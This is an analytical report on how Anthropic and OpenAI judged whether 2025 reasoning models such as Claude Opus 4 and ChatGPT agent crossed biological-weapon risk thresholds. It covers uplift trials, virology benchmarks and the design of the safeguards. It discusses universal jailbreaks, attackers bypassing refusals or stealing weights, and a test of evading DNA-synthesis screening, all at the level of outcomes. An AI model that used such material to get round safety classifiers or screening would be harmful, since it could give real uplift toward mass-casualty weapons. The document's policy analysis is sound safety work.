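# How reasoning models reached developers' biological-risk thresholds in 2025, and whether the safeguards came in time

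## What capability thresholds are and what crossing one requires

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July. Each company applied safeguards it had reserved for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Neither had shown that its model could do this, but neither was still confident enough to rule it out. Both described the safeguards as a precaution.

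A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer sets in advance. When a model reaches it, the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, was at version 2.2 when Claude Opus 4 came out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached version 2 in April. Each company wrote its own thresholds, and its own executives decide whether a model has reached one. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides, although the board of directors can reverse the decision. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.

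### Why reasoning models raised the question

Both releases were reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report that accompanied two such models in April 2025, says this training teaches a model to try different strategies and recognize its own mistakes. The models can also use tools partway through the chain, such as running a web search or a few lines of code, and then continue reasoning from the result.

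Building a biological weapon takes much more than one secret fact. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists and, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), described the processes as requiring considerable knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and usually held up at one or more bottleneck steps. A chatbot that answers in one pass can supply a fact, but helping someone through a long plan requires keeping track of earlier choices, noticing that a step will fail, and finding an alternative. Training on chains of thought rewards similar abilities.

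Browsing adds another kind of help. Deep research, an OpenAI product built on an early version of o3, searches the internet in many steps and adjusts its search based on what it finds. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that browsing raised the model's score on unpublished virology questions from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The answers were not online, so the model must have found useful background. ChatGPT agent then combined deep research with a remote browser it could operate and a terminal for running code.

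Reasoning can also make a model safer, since the model can reason about its developer's safety rules before it responds to a suspicious request. But it has given developers more work in assessing models. OpenAI noted in its framework that reasoning advances can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so it was releasing better models more often. For each release that could plausibly reach a threshold, the developer has to determine whether it does.

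### The wording of the two thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is called CBRN-3, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Under the detailed definition, a model crosses it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start.

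The policy's summary table defines the threshold slightly differently, as the model helping people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. Read strictly, the detailed definition is easier to meet, because help with any one stage would count. Anthropic does not comment on the difference.

OpenAI's threshold is High capability in its biological and chemical category. A model reaches it by giving novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The baseline for comparison is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A higher level, Critical, covers systems that could help experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or that could complete the work without human intervention.

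OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds both apply to roughly the same kind of person, someone with an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI specifies a *relevant* background and Anthropic only a basic STEM one, so OpenAI's novice may know slightly more at the start. The thresholds differ more in the weapons they cover. Anthropic's covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas OpenAI moved the last two into a separate research category, partly because it cannot fully study them outside classified settings.

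A fixed baseline year lets a developer see the total gain across models, which could grow large even if each model improved only slightly on the one before it. OpenAI gave almost exactly this reason for its decision on ChatGPT agent, saying that each recent gain might seem minor alone but that together they could carry a model over the threshold. The choice of year also matters because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A 2021 baseline excludes modern chatbots, while "2023-level online resources" could be read as including the early ones. Anthropic probably did not intend that reading, since it described its target in its May 2025 announcement as help beyond what is possible without large language models. It also conceded in its policy that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice.

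Neither company published a number for "significantly" or "meaningful". The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that High leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. That complaint is fair and also applies to CBRN-3. Anthropic said that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold and that it kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities instead. Secrecy is defensible because a precise public list would show attackers where models help most, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a ruling against the definition.

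### What each threshold triggers

Crossing CBRN-3 requires Anthropic to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has two parts. The Deployment Standard covers people who use the model through Anthropic's products. The company must map the ways an attacker could misuse the model, build several layers of defense, and show through red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. It must also monitor use, fix breaches quickly, and set rules for trusted users who receive looser restrictions.

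The Security Standard concerns theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the product's safeguards. Anthropic aims for strong protection against criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard excludes state programs that target the company specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. According to Anthropic's version history, the revision of 14 May 2025 narrowed which insiders the standard covers.

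OpenAI's High threshold likewise requires both kinds of protection. For misuse, the company must argue that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It can argue that the model resists attack, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that access is restricted to people it trusts. OpenAI warns against treating its examples of safeguards as a checklist. For security, it lists practices such as strict access limits, continuous monitoring and outside audits, but does not specify which attackers they should defeat, so Anthropic's security promise is easier to test.

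OpenAI must have its misuse safeguards ready before external release, but its security controls apply during development. Anthropic commits to pausing training of a comparable or stronger model if ASL-3 security is not in place. If it cannot meet the ASL-3 standards immediately, it may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If it cannot do that either, it must withdraw the model or delete the weights.

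Anthropic also wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and put the world at serious risk. OpenAI reserved a similar right, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### Measuring uplift

Both definitions concern uplift, the improvement a model gives a person over what that person could do with other tools, such as internet search. The direct way to measure uplift is to give two groups the same task, provide only one of them with the model, and compare the results. Running the real task would be unethical, so developers instead have participants write plans that experts grade, or have the model answer questions about laboratory work. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet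 4, Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. Written exercises largely leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

Developers prefer to run these tests on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because when a normal model declines to answer, its score reveals little about its knowledge. Under Anthropic's policy, testers should assume that attackers may bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, either of which would remove the refusals. For the same reason, OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse. It treats even those results as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better prompting or software around the model might improve them.

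A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and a rule-in test is meant to show that it has crossed one. On a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score under 50% as ruling the danger out, a score over 80% as ruling it in, and anything in between as a reason for further evaluation. In a trial where people drafted weapons acquisition plans with or without the model, the company calculated uplift by dividing the average score of the group with the model by that of the group without it. It considered a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Scores stop at 100%, so a ratio of 5 is possible only if the group without the model averages 20% or less.

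Many available tests can only rule danger out. A model that cannot answer exam questions about virology is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If a model answers them better than experts, the test no longer provides reassurance, but the result doesn't show that the model could help someone make a working weapon. As models improve, they pass the easier tests one by one, and the developer loses its grounds for ruling danger out well before it has grounds for concluding that the model is dangerous.

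### "Not ruled out" and "crossed"

Claude Opus 4 was in that gap. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold, but could not "clearly rule out" the risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the same in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* and described the worry as a model giving uplift to a novice terrorist. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside Opus 4, stayed under the older ASL-2 safeguards because Anthropic judged it to be below the threshold.

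Under Anthropic's policy, this kind of uncertainty has the same consequence as a positive finding. The company must act as though a model has crossed the threshold unless it can make an affirmative case that the model is sufficiently far below it. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a "substantial period" in which it cannot show that models are close to the threshold but cannot dismiss the risk either. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if later testing cleared the model.

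OpenAI's framework has no equivalent default for a model whose status stays unclear, though OpenAI does commit to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group may find that a model has crossed, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI's wording for ChatGPT agent also differs from Anthropic's. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but was treating the launch as High anyway. OpenAI could have written this while holding any of a wide range of private estimates of the danger.

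So Anthropic followed a rule, while OpenAI used its discretion. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had released deep research and o3 without declaring High capability, though it described both as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Anthropic's rule required showing that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it is hard to see how a model on the cusp could have met that requirement.

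### Biology first, and over weeks or months

Both thresholds mention chemical weapons, but the companies concentrated on biology because the possible harm is greater. A contagious pathogen, unlike a chemical agent, can spread far beyond the people it first reaches, and Anthropic said it was most concerned about consequences such as pandemics. OpenAI cited the higher potential severity of biological threats and uses its biological tests as indicators for the whole category. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes.

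The safeguards also prioritized biological weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic described its new classifier guards as covering CBRN information. These guards are separate models that read prompts and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. In a footnote to its longer report, however, Anthropic specified that the guards at first covered only biological weapons. For chemical weapons, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the model's training to refuse and on older protections.

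The companies also assumed that an attack would take a long time. OpenAI and its outside experts mapped the steps an attacker would need and concluded that someone would have to probe the model persistently over "weeks or months" to cause harm. Anthropic gave no figure, but its experts also pointed to long processes that need repeated interactions.

Much of the safeguard design follows from how many answers an attacker needs. No practical filter would be adequate if one answer were enough, because a single lapse could be catastrophic. When an attacker needs hundreds of good answers, the main danger is a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a domain. Both companies made such jailbreaks their chief concern. Anthropic said explicitly that it was not trying to stop narrower jailbreaks or the extraction of single, commonly available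 facts. A long campaign also gives the developer time to notice and ban the account or fix the weakness the attacker is using.

The assumption could weaken as models improve. Anthropic said it was uncertain how long an attacker would need access. Two virologists from SecureBio who tested ChatGPT agent found that they could fit more tasks into a single interaction than with earlier models, so an attacker might need fewer conversations, which would give monitors fewer chances to detect the misuse.

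### The sequence of releases in 2025

OpenAI had signaled its decision in June, when Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level. OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next flagship model, the same precautionary treatment as ChatGPT agent.

| 2025 | Release | Developer's finding on biological risk |
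| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Deep research (OpenAI) | Medium under the older framework; "on the cusp" of helping novices |
| April | o3 (OpenAI) | Below High under version 2 of the framework; still "on the cusp" |
| May | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | CBRN-3 not ruled out; ASL-3 applied as a precaution |
| July | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | No definitive evidence of High capability; treated as High as a precaution |
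| August | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Reasoning version treated as High as a precaution |

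## Claude Opus 4: the tests and Anthropic's decision

Anthropic settled part of the May decision before it had the test results. After launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 even if it had not established that the model needed it. In its report on activating the standard, Anthropic said it wanted the protections working before they became obligatory, and wanted an early start on the refinements it expected them to need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved somewhat on stand-in tasks for biological weapons work, so Anthropic expected that later models would soon come near the threshold or cross it.

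The tests of Claude Opus 4 therefore did not trigger the safeguards, but they could still show that ASL-3 was too weak for the model or unnecessary. Testing mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic could keep that model under ASL-2 only if the results ruled out the need for ASL-3.

Anthropic tested many snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training. Some had full safety training and others were helpful-only. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so the company compiled the highest scores across all of them in a report for its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. An internal team called Alignment Stress Testing reviewed and criticized the report before the two made their decision. The public system card mostly gives the final model's scores, and Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive.

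Seven of the published biological tests bear on CBRN-3:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquisition-planning trial | 2.8× or less acceptable; 5× or more a significant additional risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Expert red-teaming | No number; a written judgment | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
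| Long-form virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| DNA-screening evasion | One workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench, four tasks | Human level on all four | Three of four | None, but close on three |

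### The acquisition-planning trial

The test that came closest to measuring uplift directly was a planning exercise. Anthropic hired outside participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave them up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards and could use its extended thinking mode and research tool. Participants could use any software, but Anthropic gave them no hints on how to use it. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps.

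The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, compared with 42% ± 11% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for the group with Claude Opus 4. That gives an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Anthropic presumably calculated these from unrounded averages, since the rounded ones give 1.68 and 2.52. On Deloitte's updated rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 1.53× in the previous round of testing.

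Every participant made critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to ruin a plan. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these errors than the control group. So Opus 4 helped people write much better plans, but probably none that would have worked as written.

At 2.53×, Claude Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the 2.8× line, but the figure is very imprecise. If the control group's true average was at the top of its margin of error and the Opus 4 group's was at the bottom, the ratio was 50/38, or about 1.3×. In the opposite case it was 76/12, or about 6.3×. These are rough outer limits, since both averages are unlikely to be so far off in opposite directions. Treating the two errors as independent gives a range of roughly 1.4× to 4.4×.

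Anthropic did not specify what the ± figures measure. They may show how much individual participants differed, rather than how uncertain the averages are. In that case the averages are more reliable, and with nine people in each group the range narrows to about 2.1× to 3.0×. The 2.8× line falls inside the range on all these readings. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because its average is low, so a small change in it moves the ratio a lot. With that average at 25%, the ratio could not have exceeded 4×, so it could not have reached the 5× line.

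Anthropic's stated reason for not ruling out CBRN-3 was that the result was "sufficiently close" to the threshold. Its policy required it to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and the measured uplift of 2.53× was only about a tenth below 2.8×. Uplift had also risen from 1.53× in a single model generation. However, a written plan leaves out the hands-on work. Anthropic acknowledged this but used a similar threshold anyway, to be conservative.

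It was unclear how much protection the difficulty of lab work provides. Most of the experts Anthropic surveyed thought that tacit knowledge (skill that is hard to put into words) was important, but some thought its value as a barrier might be overstated. Anthropic had one small laboratory result of its own, from 2024. Eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with an earlier version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic found no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. The study was too small and its protocols too simple to settle much, though it gave Anthropic little reason to count on the difficulty of lab work to stop a novice.

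### The virology tasks and the case for Claude Sonnet 4

In the long-form virology tasks, the model worked alone, with tools, through a complex process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic developed two of these tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science, one for each of two biological agents. Both had a design part and a laboratory protocol part, and to succeed the model had to get every subtask right. Anthropic reported the scores as "max of 5" and "pass@5", which count the model's best work over five attempts, so they show what it could do with repeated tries rather than how it would usually perform.

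Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the rule-in line of 80%. Anthropic's only comment on this in the system card was that the model's performance on both tasks had increased its concern. Six months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that a rule-in result does not by itself establish that a model has crossed a threshold, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh all the evidence. That is reasonable, particularly when the participants in the planning trial were still making critical failures, but it also means that no test result would have obliged Anthropic to declare that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3.

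Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.1, breaks down Opus 4's scores. On the two tasks, Opus 4 scored 98% and 91% for design, and 85% and 79% for the protocol. Multiplying the design and protocol scores for each task gives almost exactly the published total, so a low score on either part lowers the total. Most of the improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from design. By May 2025, then, the model was highly reliable at the design work, which is done on a computer, and somewhat less reliable at writing instructions for the lab.

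Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both above the rule-out line and in the middle zone where Anthropic's own scheme called for more evaluation. Anthropic wrote that it believed Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold." This is true, but it doesn't settle whether the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below CBRN-3, which was the test under the policy.

The better argument comes from the other tests, which together make a decent case that Sonnet 4 was about as dangerous as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had already judged safe to release under ASL-2. In the planning trial, Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70×, only a little above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.53×. Deloitte's red-teamers found the two models similar and both clearly weaker than Opus 4. On the VCT, Sonnet 4 scored below Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

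That case has some weak points:

- The participants in the planning trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. It planned further analysis but did not expect to change its decision.
- The rough calculation used above for Opus 4 gives Sonnet 4 a range of 0.8× to 4.4×, which also includes 2.8×. Only if the margins describe differences between participants does the range (about 1.4× to 2.1×) stay clear of the line.
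- On the second virology task, just 8.5 percentage points separated the two models, yet they shipped under different standards.
- The argument relies on comparison with the previous model. In discussing a different test, Anthropic warned that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold.

I think the decision on Sonnet 4 was defensible but less clear than Anthropic made it sound. Anthropic wrote in its activation report that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is hard to reconcile with two scores above the rule-out line.

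Anthropic's later practice suggests that the middle zone mattered little. Its February 2026 risk report lists Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, under ASL-2 although it had scored 76% on the first virology task. The report gives 80% as the ASL-3 threshold for these tasks and omits the 50% line.

### Red-teaming and tests of knowledge

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days in long conversations with helpful-only and standard versions of the models to find where they would help or fail an attacker. Anthropic asked the staff for a written judgment on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. They saw some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped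 many attackers from succeeding.

Several outside red-teaming partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic cited this as a reason for concern in both of its May reports but did not describe the difference. In the outside assessments, Opus 4 gave more accurate and complete answers on some weapons-related topics but still did poorly on other key parts of the process.

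Deloitte worked on four of the seven tests. It graded the planning trial, did the red-teaming, helped build the virology tasks and wrote the weapons knowledge questions. If its specialists misjudged which steps are hardest for an attacker, that mistake could affect all four results. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between results from four separate groups would be.

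The tests of knowledge were less worrying or had stopped being useful. On Deloitte's 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an earlier model each did so on 18. Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people graded the answers by hand, so a difference of one question means nothing. Still, Opus 4 showed no gain here, although the planning trial result had risen from 1.53× to 2.53×. A plausible explanation is that Opus 4 had become better at using its knowledge through a long task without knowing much more about weapons. Consistent with this, Anthropic reported better tool use and improved biology knowledge in specific areas, but mixed results on dangerous knowledge.

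On the VCT, SecureBio's test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three models beat the expert average. Anthropic called the test saturated, meaning it could no longer rule anything out. Epoch AI, a research group, doesn't count it as saturated because it judges saturation by how close models come to a perfect score.

Opus 4 nearly reached Anthropic's threshold on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark from the research organization FutureHouse. It matched or exceeded human level in understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. It fell well short in interpreting figures, and only that weakness kept it below the threshold.

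SecureBio's DNA-screening test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past the checks that synthesis companies run on orders. Across ten pathogens, every model managed one or the other, but none managed both. In the May system card, Anthropic noted that the Claude 4 models had scored lower than their predecessor on one of the test's criteria and attributed the drop to a different approach to laboratory techniques. In August, Anthropic reported that the original chart had shown the wrong scores for that criterion and one other, so at least part of the drop may never have happened. The correction didn't change the overall result, but Anthropic was interpreting many of these numbers under time pressure, shortly before a launch.

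### Ruling out the next level

Before releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to establish that the model did not need ASL-4. A model reaches the ASL-4 threshold if it could substantially help state weapons programs with moderate resources, for example by designing new weapons. Anthropic was much more confident that Opus 4 fell below this threshold.

Anthropic ran SecureBio's questions on creative engineering of harmless organisms, and Opus 4 averaged 45%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41% and Sonnet 4 37%. The margins of error were 8 to 10 points, so those scores are practically the same. Opus 4 rose to 81% when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question, but the company preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 was right. SecureBio expected human experts to score only about 10%, so the result is reassuring only in showing that Opus 4 was not much better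 than the model before it.

Six computational biology tasks developed with Faculty.ai gave firmer evidence. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four tasks. A substantial share of answers scored above it on the other two, but Anthropic found that models could sometimes do well on these by looking up published results instead of doing the analysis. A bioengineering and biosecurity expert questioned the models for two days and found some uplift in at least one place. The expert judged Opus 4 about as capable as a helpful-only version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

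A further result for Opus 4 appeared in November 2025. Anthropic had asked specialists with PhD-level training to write a protocol for a difficult virology task, again with or without a model. Those with Opus 4 scored 49.8% on average, an uplift of 1.82×, compared with 1.32× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their protocols averaged 8.36 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an uplift above 2×, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures, as an important signal. Opus 4 met neither threshold, though it clearly helped people who already knew the field.

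### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic concluded that neither Opus 4 nor Sonnet 4 needed ASL-4, and that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3. It did not settle whether Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action" and left open the possibility of returning it to ASL-2.

Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 was precautionary in the sense that it lacked proof of danger, but its policy required the standard once it had written that it could not rule out the danger. In its announcement, Anthropic presented ASL-3 as a choice, since the same policy allows it to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs.

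Jared Kaplan described the risk more vividly than the company's written reports did. He repeated that Anthropic could not rule it out, and told TIME that a person could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible." He may have meant the probabilistic model that Anthropic uses to estimate real-world risk from test results, which the system card mentions but does not describe.

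He also said that participants in the planning trial performed significantly better with Opus 4 than with Google search. The published results support this, because the margins of error around 63% and 25% do not overlap. Those results cover only written plans, though, and nobody outside the company can check the modeling that connects such plans to a working pathogen.

Kaplan justified acting on such incomplete evidence by pointing to how many people a pandemic could kill. He said most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID killed millions. He had in mind someone like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Even a small chance that a model would give such a person access to a pandemic weapon could justify expensive safeguards. This argument supports switching on ASL-3 for Opus 4 whether or not the model had crossed the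 threshold. It also makes the thinner evidence for Sonnet 4 more worrying.

### What became of the provisional status

Anthropic kept the protections in place. It released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, again under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure". The policy required a new full assessment only for a model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, and Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 was not. It ran automated tests but no new trials with people. Opus 4.1 scored 86% and 67% on the virology tasks, close to the scores of Opus 4.

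Anthropic changed its wording in November, when it wrote that it had applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.5 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". That model scored 84.5% and 91.2% on the virology tasks, above the rule-in line on both. Anthropic also put Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3, so Sonnet 4 was the last Sonnet model released under the lower standard.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it now required ASL-3 for any model whose general capabilities, as judged by automated tests, were similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. It saved the expensive planning trial for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. This was a sensible way to save money, because a trial of a stronger model would not change its safeguards. But it also meant there was no new evidence on novices. For Claude Opus 4.6, the report repeats the 2.53× from the Opus 4 trial,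 which Anthropic had not run again.

After nine months of further work, Anthropic wrote in the same report that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk posed by Opus 4 and its successors. It did not know enough about potential attackers and their skills, experts disagreed about tacit knowledge, and it could test models only on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

In 2026, Anthropic replaced CBRN-3 with a threshold called CB-1, which drops radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds both to create or obtain weapons and to deploy them. Only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage count. As written, this is a somewhat higher bar than the detailed definition of CBRN-3, under which help with any one stage was enough.

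In June 2026, Anthropic treated the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It also released Claude Sonnet 5 that month and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and that it was treating its models conservatively. It added that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when the required protections are already in place. This is true of the safeguards, but it also gives Anthropic little reason to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold.

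Anthropic made a more definite statement in September 2026, more than 15 months after it launched Opus 4. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic said only that it was "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

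## From o3 to ChatGPT agent: how OpenAI came to declare High capability

OpenAI reached its decision to declare High capability in smaller steps than Anthropic took to reach its own. It judged that deep research and o3 fell short of High when it released them, then treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High. It ran much the same biological tests on all four, so readers can compare its decisions with the scores.

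### OpenAI's biological tests

Four tests recur throughout 2025:

- Long-form questions follow the making of a biological weapon through five stages, from the idea to the release. OpenAI designed them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had worked with dangerous agents in national security settings. One of OpenAI's own models grades the answers, and a biosecurity expert checked its grading.
- A virology test from SecureBio has 350 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The average human score was 40%.
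- ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions adapted from a public FutureHouse dataset. Each one inserts a serious error into a published lab procedure and describes the result, and the model has to explain the fix without a list of answers to choose from. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took the test. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score 54%.
- A multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, also made with Gryphon Scientific, asks things that people supposedly learn only by working in the field or trying the procedure themselves. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' consensus scored 80%.

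A consensus score pools the experts' answers, so it is usually higher than a typical individual's.

Unlike Anthropic's planning trial, none of these tests measures uplift directly. In 2025, OpenAI also rarely said which baseline a model had to beat to count as High.

### Deep research: Medium, but "on the cusp"

When OpenAI published its assessment of deep research on 25 February, it was still using its older framework, which rated risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The company could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safety measures in place, so a High rating would have blocked the release until better safeguards lowered it.

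The Safety Advisory Group rated deep research Medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI added that several of its tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create such threats, and it expected a model to reach that capability in the near future.

The scores were uneven. Without its safety training, deep research scored 62% on the virology questions, well above the human average and GPT-4o, an older model that answers without a long chain of thought. It scored 72% on tacit knowledge, between the two expert baselines, but 28% on ProtocolQA, far below the median expert. Yet on BioLP-Bench, a published benchmark that also tests troubleshooting of lab protocols, o3-mini and every later model had already beaten the expert baseline of 38.4%.

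OpenAI also asked a group of experts to look at the results and try the model briefly. They concluded that deep research would not *fully* enable the average novice to create a biological threat. This did not rule out High capability, because the High threshold concerns meaningful help, which a model could give without fully enabling anyone.

### o3 and o4-mini: below High in every category

On 16 April, o3 and o4-mini became the first models OpenAI assessed under version 2 of its framework. The Safety Advisory Group found that neither reached High in any of the three tracked categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). But OpenAI repeated its February warning almost word for word, including the phrase "on the cusp" and the expectation that a model would soon cross the threshold. Because the models were below High, the framework did not require a Safeguards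 Report, the internal document in which OpenAI argues that its protections are sufficient. The company said it had deployed significant protections anyway.

Three of the four biological tests were little help in judging how close o3 was to High capability. On the long-form questions, helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% in every stage, and OpenAI thought the test was nearing saturation. Both models beat the 40% baseline on the virology test, but so did GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not described as close to High. On tacit knowledge, they scored between 63% and 80%, as deep research had. Browsing added 7 points for o3 and nothing for o4-mini.

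ProtocolQA looked more significant. A helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored 43% and was the only model in the comparison to beat the median expert. It did so by one percentage point, or about one of the 108 questions. OpenAI also warned about contamination, meaning that a model may pick up the answers instead of solving the problem. The original dataset was public, and people had discussed it online.

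The warning proved justified. By July, OpenAI had done more work to remove contamination, and o3's score had dropped below the 42% median. April's most striking biological result therefore no longer held by the time OpenAI treated o3's successor as High capability.

Outsiders contributed little to the published evidence on o3's biological risks. OpenAI gave the American and British government AI institutes early access for tests that included biology, but the three outside assessments it summarized covered autonomy, deception and cybersecurity.

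### ChatGPT agent: the tests in July

ChatGPT agent's scores on OpenAI's own tests would not alone suggest that the model had crossed the High capability threshold. On the 350 virology questions, a helpful-only version with browsing did no better than earlier models. On ProtocolQA it achieved the highest score so far, but still scored below the median expert (42%) and the expert consensus (54%). On tacit knowledge it stayed between the 63% and 80% baselines, with some help from browsing. It scored above 20% in every stage of the long-form questions, as did o3 with browsing.

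OpenAI also asked specialists from Signature Science, a contractor that Anthropic used too, to test whether the model could help design new biological threats. They found it good at synthesizing published literature but saw no significant uplift in designing threats that were novel, feasible and dangerous. None of their conversations was rated Critical, the level above High. That is reassuring about the Critical level, but it is little evidence about whether the model could help a novice copy a known weapon.

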